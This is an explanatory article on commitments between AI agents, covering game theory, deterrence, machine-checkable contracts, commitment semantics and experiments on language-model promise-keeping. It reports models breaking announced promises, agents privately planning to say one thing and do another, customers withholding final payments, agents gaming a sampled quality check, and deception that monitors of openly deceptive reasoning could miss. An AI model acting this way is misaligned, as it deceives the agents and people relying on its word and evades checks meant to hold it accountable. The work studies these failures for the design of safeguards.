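# Machine-checkable commitments and natural-language promises between AI agents

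## What makes a commitment believable

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. It sends messages, books services, edits files and makes payments. When agents of different principals deal with one another, each has to count on the other to do things later, such as finish a job, keep a document private or pay a bill. A commitment is a statement one agent makes to another about its future conduct, expecting the other to rely on it.

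An agent can make a free-text promise, which is a commitment in ordinary language with nothing attached to check or enforce what the agent then does. It can also make a machine-checkable commitment, whose terms a program can compare with evidence to decide whether the agent kept them. A signed record of a debt, a contract that moves money by fixed rules, or a guard program between an agent and its tools can work this way. Some proposals go further and have agents show each other their source code.

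One practical worry is that agents will trade with one another faster than people can supervise, as Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect in *Virtual Agent Economies*. In one of their scenarios, a robot pays a second robot to do a task nearby, and the second robot buys advice from a third agent on whether the price is fair. If the second robot never does the task, there may be no person watching to complain.

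*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when other actors believe that whoever made it will follow through. The paper calls the ability to make such commitments dual-use, because a device that makes a promise believable can also make a threat believable. In both cases, other actors need a reason to believe the agent, and a simple game shows why the agent's word is a poor one.

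### Why talk does not settle it

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The first player therefore gets more by defecting in both cases. The second player can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either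 player could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting.

The same trap arises whenever the payoffs rank in the same order, and most trade has some element of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the example of Bill and Rose, who each own a cap and prefer the other's. Each does better by keeping their own cap, whatever the other does, yet both would rather swap than not.

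Talking first does not help, because both players already know everything about the game and one that means to defect has reason to announce that it will cooperate. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that a conditional commitment would help, where one player binds itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player then gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it does better by cooperating. An unconditional commitment to cooperate would fail, because the other player could defect and get 5.

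Language models now play this game much as the theory predicts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games of this type, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Five of the models almost always defected, while GPT-4o, a 2024 model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. *CoopEval* instructed every model to maximise its own points, which made defecting the right answer to the task, so the result is weak evidence of what the models would do without that instruction. But an agent that bargains for a principal often has much the same instruction.

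### A labelling job, and what it takes to deter carelessness

Suppose a buyer agent offers a seller agent 10 to label 1,000 records. Careful work costs the seller 6, mostly in computing, and careless work costs it 2, so the seller earns 4 if it is careful and 8 if it is careless. Careful labels are worth more than 10 to the buyer, and careless ones are worth very little. If the buyer pays in advance and never checks the labels, the seller does best by being careless. A buyer that expects this won't hire the seller, and both miss a deal that would have benefited them. If the buyer pays on delivery instead, it can take the labels and keep its 10.

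Now let the buyer check the work. It catches carelessness with probability *p* and then imposes a penalty *F*. A careless seller expects to earn 8 − *pF*, against a sure 4 for a careful one. Careful work is at least as good for the seller when

*p* × *F* ≥ 4.

In general, an agent gains nothing on average from breaching a commitment if the chance of detection times the penalty is at least the gain from breach. This is called the deterrence condition. If the gain is 4 and the chance of detection is 0.5, the penalty must be at least 8. If the chance of detection falls to 0.1, the penalty must be at least 40.

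The rule comes from the economics of crime. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace it to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and to Gary Becker, who formalized it in 1968. Detection and punishment can substitute for each other, and since inspection costs money, enforcers may be tempted to inspect rarely and fine heavily. But offenders can't lose more than they have. If the seller has only 6 to lose, a detection chance of 0.5 gives an expected loss of 3, which is less than the 4 it gains from carelessness, and raising the fine above 6 changes nothing. To deter carelessness, the buyer would have to catch it two times in three. This limit matters a good deal for software agents, which may hold little money and which their owners can shut down and replace. It is one reason to ask an agent to post a bond, which is money it deposits beforehand and loses if it breaches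 the commitment.

The penalty must be larger still if the check also mistakenly fails careful work one time in ten. The seller then risks a penalty either way, so only the difference between the two probabilities deters it from careless work. The condition becomes (0.5 − 0.1) × *F* ≥ 4, so the penalty must be at least 10.

All of this assumes that the seller weighs penalties. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) doubt that an AI agent necessarily does. The law does not generally treat the agent as a person who answers for a breach, and even if it did, a legal duty would not by itself give the agent a reason to care. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) similarly notes that a language model can be told about a threatened lawsuit, but that it is unclear how reliably the model will respond. In *CoopEval*, however, models that cooperated under contracts and similar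 devices mostly justified it by their own payoff, which suggests that they can weigh penalties, although they were shown the payoffs and told to maximise them. In a real deployment, the penalty may mainly influence the principal, who loses the money and can choose or instruct the agent differently next time.

A penalty also does little about a promise the agent was never able to keep. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of promises that agents make to their users, counts a commitment as empty when nothing the agent can do would fulfill it in time. A seller agent that offers to deliver the labels on Friday, but can't run anything after the conversation ends, has made an empty commitment without intending to cheat. The threat of a fine might teach its owner to stop it from making such offers, but it won't get the labels delivered.

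### Terms, evidence, checker, consequence

A machine-checkable commitment has four parts. The terms describe the promised conduct, and the evidence is any information about whether it took place. The checker is the program or party that decides whether the terms were met, and the consequence is what happens as a result.

| Part | "I will label the records carefully" | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
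| Terms | "Carefully", undefined | At least 95 of 100 sampled labels match the buyer's own, by 18:00 |
| Evidence | Whatever the buyer happens to look at | The delivered file, its time stamp and the buyer's 100 labels |
| Checker | The buyer's opinion | A program, agreed beforehand, that counts matches |
| Consequence | None attached | The seller loses a bond of 8 if the count falls short |

The free-text promise therefore has vague terms and little else. In the deterrence condition, the evidence and the checker determine the chance of detection, and the consequence is the penalty. Vague terms lower the chance of detection because a seller can always argue about what "carefully" meant.

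Ciliberto and colleagues give a fuller example, in which a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The terms cap spending at 2,000 euros, allow the passport to go only to the consulate, and require hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10. The evidence is the log of the task, and the checker is a program through which every action of the agency's agent must pass. The consequences are that a forbidden booking does not go through, and that 300 euros stay in escrow, outside both parties' control, until the agency's agent proves that the trip and visa are in place or the contract ends and the family gets the money back. No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the parties agree at signing on a language model and a prompt, and accept the model's rating as the truth. "Machine-checkable" therefore means that a machine will return a verdict,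 even if that verdict is open to dispute.

Developers can also add a checker to a plain-text agreement. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a small board of coloured tiles, giving up a chip of the matching colour at each step. On 20 of the boards, neither agent could finish without the other's chips. Before moving, the agents negotiated over who would supply the chip for which tile. In one version, a judge model turned the deal into a short structured file, and the game carried out the transfers automatically. In another, the chat itself was the contract, and the judge read it at every turn to decide whether it covered the move. Both agents reached the goal in 79% of games with the structured file, 61% with no contract and 46% with the chat as the contract.

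That last figure is surprising, since a chat contract with an accurate judge should do better than no contract, and the two kinds of contract covered about as many tiles. The difference was in later trading. Agents with a chat contract struck about half as many further deals as agents with a structured one, and when they refused a trade, they nearly always said the contract made it unnecessary. They seem to have overestimated what the contract secured. The experiment is small (each model played only against itself, in most cases once per board) and its six models are now well behind the frontier, so the exact percentages matter less than the mechanism, which is that loose terms misled the agents that wrote them.

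### Recording, penalising, preventing

Commitments differ in how tightly they bind the seller. The loosest kind is only recorded. The seller signs a statement of what it owes, and if it fails, the buyer can show the record to a court, the seller's principal or the next customer, who decide on any penalty. A penalised commitment has the loss built in, as with the bond of 8. The seller can still be careless, but it pays if the checker catches it. The tightest kind prevents a breach by blocking the action before it takes effect.

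Research on software agents has long distinguished penalizing violations from preventing them. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, call rules "regulated" when agents can break them and are penalized for it, and "regimented" when agents cannot break them. They object that regimentation takes away the agent's discretion, which is sometimes worth having. In their example, a rule fines an agent for missing a deadline unless the agent is in an emergency. A regimented rule can make exceptions too, but somebody has to write them in beforehand.

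The case for prevention is strongest where money cannot repair the harm, as with a leaked passport. Ciliberto and colleagues add that a barrier works equally well on an agent that is indifferent to fines or has been hijacked by a malicious email, because it does not depend on the agent's goals. The barrier does need precise terms, an accurate description of what each tool does, and no way for the agent to bypass it, and it will enforce a badly drafted clause as strictly as a good one.

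Barriers also can't prevent many kinds of breach. According to *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015), regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible. In the labelling job, a guard can stop the seller from sending the buyer's records to a third party, because the seller has to use a tool to send them. But inattention doesn't involve a tool, so the guard can't prevent careless labelling. The most it can do is withhold payment when the sample fails, which is again a penalty.

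### Showing the program

An agent can also try to make its commitment believable by letting the other side read the program that will choose its action. The other side then has evidence of how the agent will decide before it acts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a program could carry out the conditional commitment described earlier by cooperating only with a program that it can see will cooperate back. *Conditional Recall* (2025) credits the idea to Moshe Tennenholtz, who in 2004 introduced program equilibrium, a set of programs, each able to read the others, in which no player gains by replacing only their own. The approach is less reliable when the reader cannot inspect all of the code or the owner can change it afterwards. For example, a seller might show the buyer a labelling program that spends the full 6 on every batch, then run a cheaper one.

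### Where repeat business fits

Much human commerce works without bonds or barriers because people expect to deal with each other again. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) lists reputation first among the ways to make a commitment hold, ahead of legal contracts, smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that hold and move assets) and submitted programs, but notes that it does not always suffice. Reputation fits the deterrence condition, with the loss of future earnings as the penalty. Suppose the buyer always notices careless work eventually and never hires a careless seller again, and that after each good job there is a probability *d* of another. A careful seller expects to earn 4 / (1 − *d*) in total, while a careless one earns 8. Careful work earns at least as much once *d* reaches one half. The seller must not know which job is the last, because it would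 then be careless on that job, and the buyer, foreseeing this, would have no reason to offer it.

Reputation has so far produced less cooperation among AI agents than the arithmetic suggests. Tewolde and colleagues scored each arrangement from 0, where everybody defects, to 1, where everybody cooperates, with an 80% chance of another round. Repeated play with the same partner scored 0.59. When partners changed every round and players could see each other's records, the score was 0.32, and it fell to 0.23 when the records also covered the partners' earlier partners. Contracts that attach payments to actions scored 0.80. Wyse and colleagues suggest that reputation is also weakened because an owner can start and stop agents at will, so an agent may not have a stable identity that a reputation can attach to.

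There is still a good case for checking, but the labelling job also shows how a check can fail. Suppose the seller learns which 100 records the buyer will sample. It labels those carefully, at a cost of 0.6, and the other 900 carelessly, at a cost of 1.8. It earns 7.6, passes the test and keeps both its bond and its clean reputation. It has also kept 3.6 of the 4 it could gain by cheating, which the penalty was meant to deter. The seller has moved its deception from conduct the check covers to conduct it does not, which is called displacement here. For each of the devices that follow, the question is whether it reduces deception between agents or mostly displaces it.

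## Free-text promises and how often AI agents keep them

A free-text promise is the easiest commitment for an agent to make, since it takes only a message. It carries no penalty, so by the deterrence condition any gain from breaking it is enough to tempt the agent. Some promises still hold because the sender would gain nothing by breaking them, and people often keep promises even when doing so costs them money. Several recent experiments have tested whether AI agents do the same.

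### When a costless message can be believed

Talk does not help in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can in the Stag Hunt, where hunters can catch a stag only by working together. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) uses a four-player version. Each player gets 10 if all four hunt the stag. A player that hunts hare gets 3 whatever the others do, and a player that hunts the stag gets nothing if anyone else hunts hare.

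All four players hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is all four hunting hare. Hunting stag is worth the risk only if the chance that all three others do the same is at least 0.3. If they decide independently, each must be about 67% likely to hunt stag, so a player that knows nothing about the others may well choose hare. If all four first say "stag", each has reason to expect the others to hunt stag, and none gains by breaking its promise.

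*Cheap Talk*, a 1996 article by the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, discusses two tests for a statement of intent. A statement is self-committing if the sender would want to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I will hunt the stag" passes both tests in the four-player game, where a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do and so has no reason to mislead them. "I will cooperate" fails both in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player still does better by defecting when its partner believes the promise, and a player that intends to defect also wants to be believed. The seller's promise to label records carefully fails in the same way if the buyer pays in advance.

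A small change in the payoffs can give a hunter a reason to lie. If a hare hunter catches more when its partner is away hunting the stag, it gains by falsely saying "stag", even though an honest stag hunter would still keep its word. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that announcements in such a game convey nothing. Farrell and Rabin recognized the problem but suspected that talk would help anyway.

Messages can also describe facts that only the sender knows. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that the closer the two sides' interests are, the more precise a believable message can be. Suppose the seller knows how difficult a batch of records is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. The buyer wants to pay for exactly that much care, and the seller wants it to pay for 0.1 more. The seller would inflate an exact figure, so the buyer can't trust one, but it can trust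 a choice between "easy" for anything below 0.3 and "hard" for anything above. The buyer then pays for the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A seller with a batch of exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so sellers with easier batches prefer to say "easy" and those with harder ones prefer "hard". If the seller wanted 0.25 more, the cut-off would fall to zero and the buyer could learn nothing from any message.

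### Promises between people

People keep more promises than these tests predict. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg had one player choose between 5 for each player and letting a partner decide. The partner could take 14 and leave the first player nothing, or take 10 and roll a die that gave the first player 12 five times in six and nothing otherwise. A first player who got nothing therefore couldn't be sure the partner had taken the 14.

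A partner who cares only about money takes the 14, and a first player who expects this keeps the 5. When partners could first send a written message, the share who chose to roll increased from a little under half to about two thirds, and more first players trusted them. Charness and Dufwenberg attribute this to guilt, since a promise raises the other person's expectations and most people dislike disappointing someone who is counting on them.

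It is unclear how much of this applies when one side is a machine. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a language model. The people cooperated at high rates, but mostly by following conditional rules, and they didn't develop the trust that people develop in each other.

### Nine models and promises they did not write

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of promise-keeping by language models. It tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since overtaken by newer models, in six games, each played once. Depending on the game, players fish in a lake that collapses if they take too much, pay into a shared pool, split a restaurant bill, decide who will volunteer for a task that lowers the volunteer's own payoff, choose whether to go to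 a bar that is fun only when it is under half full, or work on a project that pays according to the lowest effort any player makes.

In each prompt, the researchers gave one model the rules, told it what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, and asked for its actual choice. The models did not play against one another. The researchers wrote the announcements themselves and tested every distinct combination for groups of three, four and five. They asked each question five times and took the most common answer.

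On average, the models broke the promise in 56.6% of scenarios. Qwen3-30B broke it least often (29.4%) and Gemini 3 Flash most often (68.2%). The other seven fell between 54% and 67%.

The public goods game is the clearest case of a breach at the other players' expense. Each of three players has 5 tokens and may put any number into a pool, which is multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. If all three promise 5 and keep their word, the pool grows from 15 to 22.5 and each gets 7.5. If one breaks its promise and gives nothing, the pool grows from 10 to 15 and each gets 5. That player also keeps its own 5 tokens, so it ends with 10, a gain of 2.5 over keeping its word. The other two end with 5, a loss of 2.5 each.

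In this game, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke 83% of their promises. One in six assigned promises was to give nothing, and a model could not profit by breaking that promise, so these models broke practically every promise to give something. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 42% to 49% of its promises, depending on group size, and Qwen3-30B broke none.

Shi and colleagues sort breaches into four types by how each affects the model's own payoff and the group. They count how often a model committed each type in the scenarios that allowed it.

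| Type of breach | Model's own payoff | Outcome for the group | Rate where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not rise | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not rise | No better | 19.3% |

Because the rate for win-win breaches is high, the headline figure of 56.6% includes many broken promises that it would be odd to call betrayals. In one scenario, three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they catch more than 9 fish in total. The other two have announced 4 each and the model has announced 2, so if all three keep their word, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. By catching 1 instead, the model breaks its promise and saves everyone's catch.

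The win-win label can also understate the harm of a broken promise, because it assumes that everyone else does what they announced. In the volunteering game, a volunteer gets 0, the others get 1 as long as somebody volunteers, and everyone gets −5 if nobody does. Suppose two of three players have promised to volunteer. Each can back out expecting the other to volunteer, and each withdrawal counts as win-win. If both back out, all three players get −5.

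In most breaches, the agent's explanation did not acknowledge breaking a promise. GPT-5.1 graded the explanations for 20,428 breaches from 1 (no mention of the announcement) to 5 (open strategic reasoning about it). About 54% received a 1 or a 2, meaning they ignored the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging a departure from it. GPT-5-nano, for example, promised to catch 1 fish but caught 5, explaining only that 5 was safe and gave the highest payoff. Shi and colleagues conclude that most promise-breaking looks more like unreflective pursuit of payoff than planned deceit, and that safety measures aimed at openly deceptive reasoning could miss it.

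That conclusion depends heavily on two small models. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano produced over a quarter of the breaches, and 87% of their breaches got the bottom two grades, compared with 42% for the other seven models. The models were also asked for only "brief reasoning", which can leave out things they took into account. In one published example, the model argues for keeping the promise but its recorded choice breaks it, so some explanations may not match the choices they accompany.

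The bigger limits are in the set-up. Each model was told what it had announced instead of choosing what to say, and a person in that position might not feel bound either. Shi and colleagues reply that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break its own, which is plausible, but this experiment could not show it. The prompts also told each model to maximise its payout in a single round with no penalty, which comes close to telling it to break the promise whenever that would increase its payout. Qwen3-30B mostly kept its promises under the same prompt, but it also passed up most of the breaches that would have helped it without hurting anyone, so weak calculation may explain its record better than loyalty does. The experiment does show that a public announcement does little to constrain most of these models once they are told to maximise their payout.

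### Ten rounds with the agents' own promises

In a second experiment by largely the same team, the agents wrote their own announcements. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put five agents in each group and ran the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan that included what it would do and say. It then read the announcements of the agents before it, made its own public announcement, and chose its action in private. After the round, it saw what everyone had done and gave each of the others a trust score, which went into its next plan.

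The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick. In groups made up of a single model, the rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (lowest-effort project) | 96.7% (restaurant bill) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (lowest-effort project) | 61.9% (volunteering) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% (shared lake) | 98.6% (bar) |

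The project game rewards everyone for matching the lowest effort, so an honest announcement helps its sender. Unsurprisingly, two of the three models were most honest in this game. A single honesty score for each model would hide such differences between games.

Agents planned most of their breaches. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, over 90% of breaches followed a private plan in which the agent had written that it would say one thing and do another. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteering game, where it planned only 4.5% of its breaches. It seems to have announced sincerely and then changed its mind after reading the other announcements.

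Agents that broke their promises at similarly high rates could behave quite differently. In the restaurant game, five diners split the bill equally. Each gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but any one diner does better by ordering the expensive dish. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements 96.7% of the time, ordered the expensive dish and earned 2. Llama agents broke theirs 98.4% of the time and earned 2.99, because they kept announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one.

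Agents could also become more honest without earning more. When one Claude agent joined four GPT agents at the table, nearly all of them began by announcing "cheap" and ordering expensive. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing "expensive". Trust scores rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0 out of 5, but every agent still earned 2. The agents had learned to send accurate messages, which is useful, but they hadn't learned to make and keep promises that would raise their earnings.

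Results were worse in mixed groups that included Llama. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced it, as if those announcements were binding, while GPT and Claude agents ordered the expensive dish regardless. A lone Llama agent earned 0.82 per round among four GPT agents, who earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 while they earned 2.62 each. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. Llama did even worse when it spoke last, because it had heard every other announcement and so had more false statements to believe. The gaps were much smaller in the other games, where following another agent's announcement benefits that agent less directly.

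The figure for planned deceit is somewhat doubtful, because the planning prompt asked each agent separately what it intended to do and what it would say in public, which rather suggests that the answers might differ. The same team, Shi, Zhang and colleagues, tested this in a follow-up, *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*. They placed GPT-5.4 agents in a simulated settlement where they gathered resources and talked freely, with no mention of deception or strategy in the prompts. Deception appeared in 28.65% of messages even when all the agents shared the same goal, and in 21.65% when their goals competed. Agents with shared goals mostly deceived on impulse, while competing agents mostly planned their deception, usually by withholding information. In 61% to 93% of the rounds with planned deception, the agents sent no deceptive message. A count of broken promises would leave out these cases,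 because an agent that stays silent has made no promise.

### Contracts that run for weeks

One-round games leave out most of what makes real agreements hard, such as deliveries spread over time and costs nobody can foresee. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called ContractSim that includes these. A customer agent and a supplier agent negotiate a catering contract in ordinary English, then carry it out over eleven weeks, alternating between payment and production. Ingredient prices change, food spoils and deliveries go missing, and only the supplier can see this. Nothing enforces the contract. The test used Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol, which are newer than the models in the promise games.

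In 162 negotiations, the agents reached 159 agreements. The contracts were close to the best available when supply was predictable, but when it was very uncertain, the agents often agreed to terms that were against their own interests. In one such environment, only three of the nine pairings of models reached contracts that on average left both sides better off than no deal. Across all environments, 15.1% of the contracts failed to benefit both sides. A simple program that started with high demands and gradually lowered them did better than the models. Bad bargains matter for promise-keeping because an agent that has agreed to lose money has a reason to break the agreement.

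For the second stage, the researchers generated 180 contracts themselves so that poor negotiating would not distort the results. Each model played against a program that kept the contract for as long as the other side did. GPT-5.6-Sol breached first in 90% of its games as the customer, typically by withholding the last payment after it had received all the food. A customer that makes five of the six payments complies in 83% of its turns, which is almost exactly the rate Sajja and colleagues measured. Judged by that average alone, GPT-5.6-Sol would seem fairly reliable, even though nearly every supplier lost its final payment. The breaches earned it about 6% more than a customer program that honoured the contract.

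Suppliers breached less often than customers. Claude Opus 5 breached as a supplier in 41.7% of games, GPT-5.6-Sol in 28.9% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16.1%. A supplier program that tried to comply still failed in 2.8% of games, because bad luck can make a contract impossible to keep. In one game, a Claude supplier delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients. It then stopped because it had worked out that losing the payments would cost less than cooking. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 93.6% of customer breaches as deliberate, but only 55.6% of breaches by suppliers, whose job is harder.

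But difficulty does not explain the breaches. In the uncertain environments, the models breached about as often when a contract had a 95% chance of being achievable as when it had a 55% chance. When Sajja and colleagues told the agents not to breach first, or told them that they would deal with each other again, the rate of unprovoked breach fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The agents also lost much of their extra profit, and suppliers earned much less than the compliant program.

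So these models can keep a contract when instructed to, and much of their promise-breaking is a choice that their principals could change. This helps the other side very little, because a supplier usually can't see its customer's prompt, and the customer's principal earns more by leaving the instruction out. The models also performed contracts they hadn't negotiated, with partners they couldn't talk to once work began. A chance to renegotiate might have prevented some breaches.

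### Where plain talk has helped

Talk works well for AI agents in the games where the theory predicts it will. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four different models play a Stag Hunt. Cooperation rose from 0% without communication to 96.7% when each model could broadcast a single word beforehand.

The same researchers tested communication in a public goods game in which players could pay to punish each other, and its effect depended on the multiplier applied to contributions. With a multiplier of 1.6, talking raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5, because others exploited and punished agents that signalled cooperation. With a multiplier of 4, talking raised contributions from 55% to 100% and payoffs rose slightly. Much of the difference comes from how much a player gets back from its own contribution.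 If four players share the pool equally, a multiplier of 1.6 returns 0.4 of each token to the player that gave it. A multiplier of 4 returns the whole token, so players lose nothing by giving and have no reason to lie about it.

Small models also cooperated more after talking in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, used the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the table in the previous section, with ten rounds and no announced end. One-sentence messages raised the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated from 42% to 72%. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, so this increase doesn't contradict the theory, even though a single-round analysis gives little reason to expect it. The increase may also have little to do with trust. Without messages, two of the four models switched mechanically between cooperating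 and defecting almost every round, and messages largely stopped the switching. For one of those models, even unrelated text about grass and squares made switching less likely, though a real message from the partner had a larger effect.

An agent that has learned to rely on talk is easy to exploit. El Mir and colleagues added a player to the Stag Hunt that always said "stag" and always hunted hare, so the group could never succeed. After one round, the other agents' rate of hunting stag fell from 98% to 43%, but over five rounds they still chose stag half the time, which earned them nothing. Models that switched to hare for good after the first betrayal earned 2.42 per round, and those that kept trying stag earned 0.45.

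### What free text can express

Despite these weaknesses, free text is useful because it can often carry content that a fixed format can't. A buyer might tell the labelling agent: "If any of these look like medical records, stop and ask me, and don't bill me for the wait." A form with fields for price, quantity and deadline has no place for that. According to Sajja and colleagues, a list of prices and quantities also can't express obligations that change over time, terms that depend on events, or assurances about quality, but language can. A loosely worded term can also cover a situation that neither side anticipated.

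The agents in their experiment could add any clause they liked, for example to let the supplier substitute one dish for another or carry a shortfall over to the next week. However, none of the agreed contracts contained such a clause unless the prompt encouraged it, even though the right clauses would have made better deals possible. All the final agreements fitted the structured form that the researchers used for scoring, so a form would have worked just as well for these deals. When the prompt encouraged the agents to write such clauses, they did, but the contracts became little more likely to succeed.

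Two agents can also read the same free text differently. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) describes a trade-off between a small language with fixed meanings and a broad one that allows free expression, and notes that even shared words may mean different things to each agent. In the restaurant game, Llama-4-Maverick acted as if "I'll order the cheap dish" bound the speaker, while GPT-5.2 treated it as non-binding. Both understood the sentence but differed over whether saying it created an obligation, which the message didn't specify.

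## Structured messages that record who owes what to whom

A structured message has a separate field for its type, where the sender can state whether the message is a promise or only a prediction of what the sender will do. Researchers began designing such formats for software agents in the late 1980s, then argued for years about what each type should mean, particularly whether a promise is a fact about the sender's mind or about the public record.

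### Message types defined by the sender's mind

The formats borrow from speech act theory, which treats some sentences as actions. For example, a person can resign by saying "I resign". In the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), which came out of a US defence research programme, each message has a type, a sender, a receiver and some content. KQML had a "tell" type for passing on a fact and other types for asking questions or subscribing to a service, but none for promising. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, developed a rival language, FIPA ACL, whose types include "inform", "request" and "agree".

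FIPA defined these types by what the sender believes and intends. An agent should send an "inform" only if it believes the content. It sends an "agree", the type closest to a promise, to tell the receiver that it intends to carry out an action. A seller therefore misuses the language if it agrees to label 1,000 records without intending to.

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, objected in 1998 that no outsider can check whether an agent follows FIPA's definition, because that depends on what the seller intended when it sent the message. A standard is useful only if people can work out which agent failed to follow it when a deal goes wrong. Reading the seller's code may not help, since few programs keep a list labelled "intentions", and two programs with the same list could still act differently. In practice, the seller counts as compliant if its developer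 says it is. Singh adds in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that such definitions don't suit most applications, because different people build the agents and there is no uniform way to determine what each one believes.

The definitions also ruled out some ordinary business messages. Singh (2018), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, notes that before a FIPA agent sends an "inform", it must believe the receiver doesn't already know the content. Taken literally, this rule would prevent a buyer from closing a negotiation with "so the price is 10", because the seller already knows the price.

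The objection applies to language models too. In *When Agents Lie*, the agents' private plans revealed their deceit, but those plans existed because the experimenters asked for them. A trading partner would have seen only the public messages.

### Commitments as public facts

Singh proposed defining messages by the obligations they create in public. At an auction, the winning bidder owes the price whether or not they meant to pay. In the same way, an agent that sends a promise owes what it promised, whatever it intended. The usual notation for such a social commitment is

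C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

The debtor commits to the creditor to bring about a result if a condition comes true. The messages are the evidence of this commitment, so a buyer can hold a seller to it without seeing the seller's program, which may be a trade secret.

The debtor *creates* a commitment by sending the promise. Nothing is due until the condition comes true. The commitment is then *detached*, and the debtor owes the result. The debtor *discharges* the commitment by bringing about the result before the deadline, and *violates* it if the deadline passes first. A commitment whose condition never comes true expires.

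The parties can also change a commitment after it is made. The creditor can *release* the debtor, but the debtor can't release itself. The debtor can *delegate* the commitment to another agent, which becomes the new debtor. Versions of the model differ on whether the original debtor stays liable if the new one fails, so the parties should specify this in any contract that allows delegation.

### Checking the labelling job against a log

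Suppose the buyer pays for the labels after they pass a test. The deal then consists of two commitments:

- C(seller, buyer, the buyer sends 1,000 records by 12:00, the seller delivers 1,000 labels by 18:00 and at least 95 of the 100 sampled ones match the buyer's own)
- C(buyer, seller, the labels pass that test, the buyer pays 10 by 20:00)

A checker can read the log one entry at a time and update both.

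| Time | Entry in the log | Seller's commitment | Buyer's commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Seller offers these terms | Created | None yet |
| 09:05 | Buyer accepts | Created | Created |
| 10:00 | Buyer sends 1,000 records | Detached | Created |
| 17:40 | Seller delivers 1,000 labels | Detached | Created |
| 17:50 | Counting program reports 96 matches | Discharged | Detached |
| 20:00 | No payment has arrived | Discharged | Violated |

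The delivery at 17:40 does not discharge the seller's commitment, because nobody has tested the labels yet. The entry at 17:50 discharges it and makes the buyer's payment due. The buyer then breaches by doing nothing, so no message records the breach. To detect it, the checker needs a clock and a complete log. If the buyer paid through a bank that doesn't report to the log, the checker would report a breach that never happened. Without the deadline "by 20:00", the buyer could always pay later, so the checker could never prove a breach from the log.

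A different log could have led to a different verdict. If the program had counted only 93 matches, the seller could still have sent a better file before 18:00. Otherwise, it would have violated its commitment, and the buyer would have owed nothing. If the buyer had never sent the records, the seller's commitment would have expired at noon. If the seller had found 200 unreadable records at 15:00, only the buyer could have released it from labelling them. The seller could not have reduced its commitment by announcing that it would label only the other 800.

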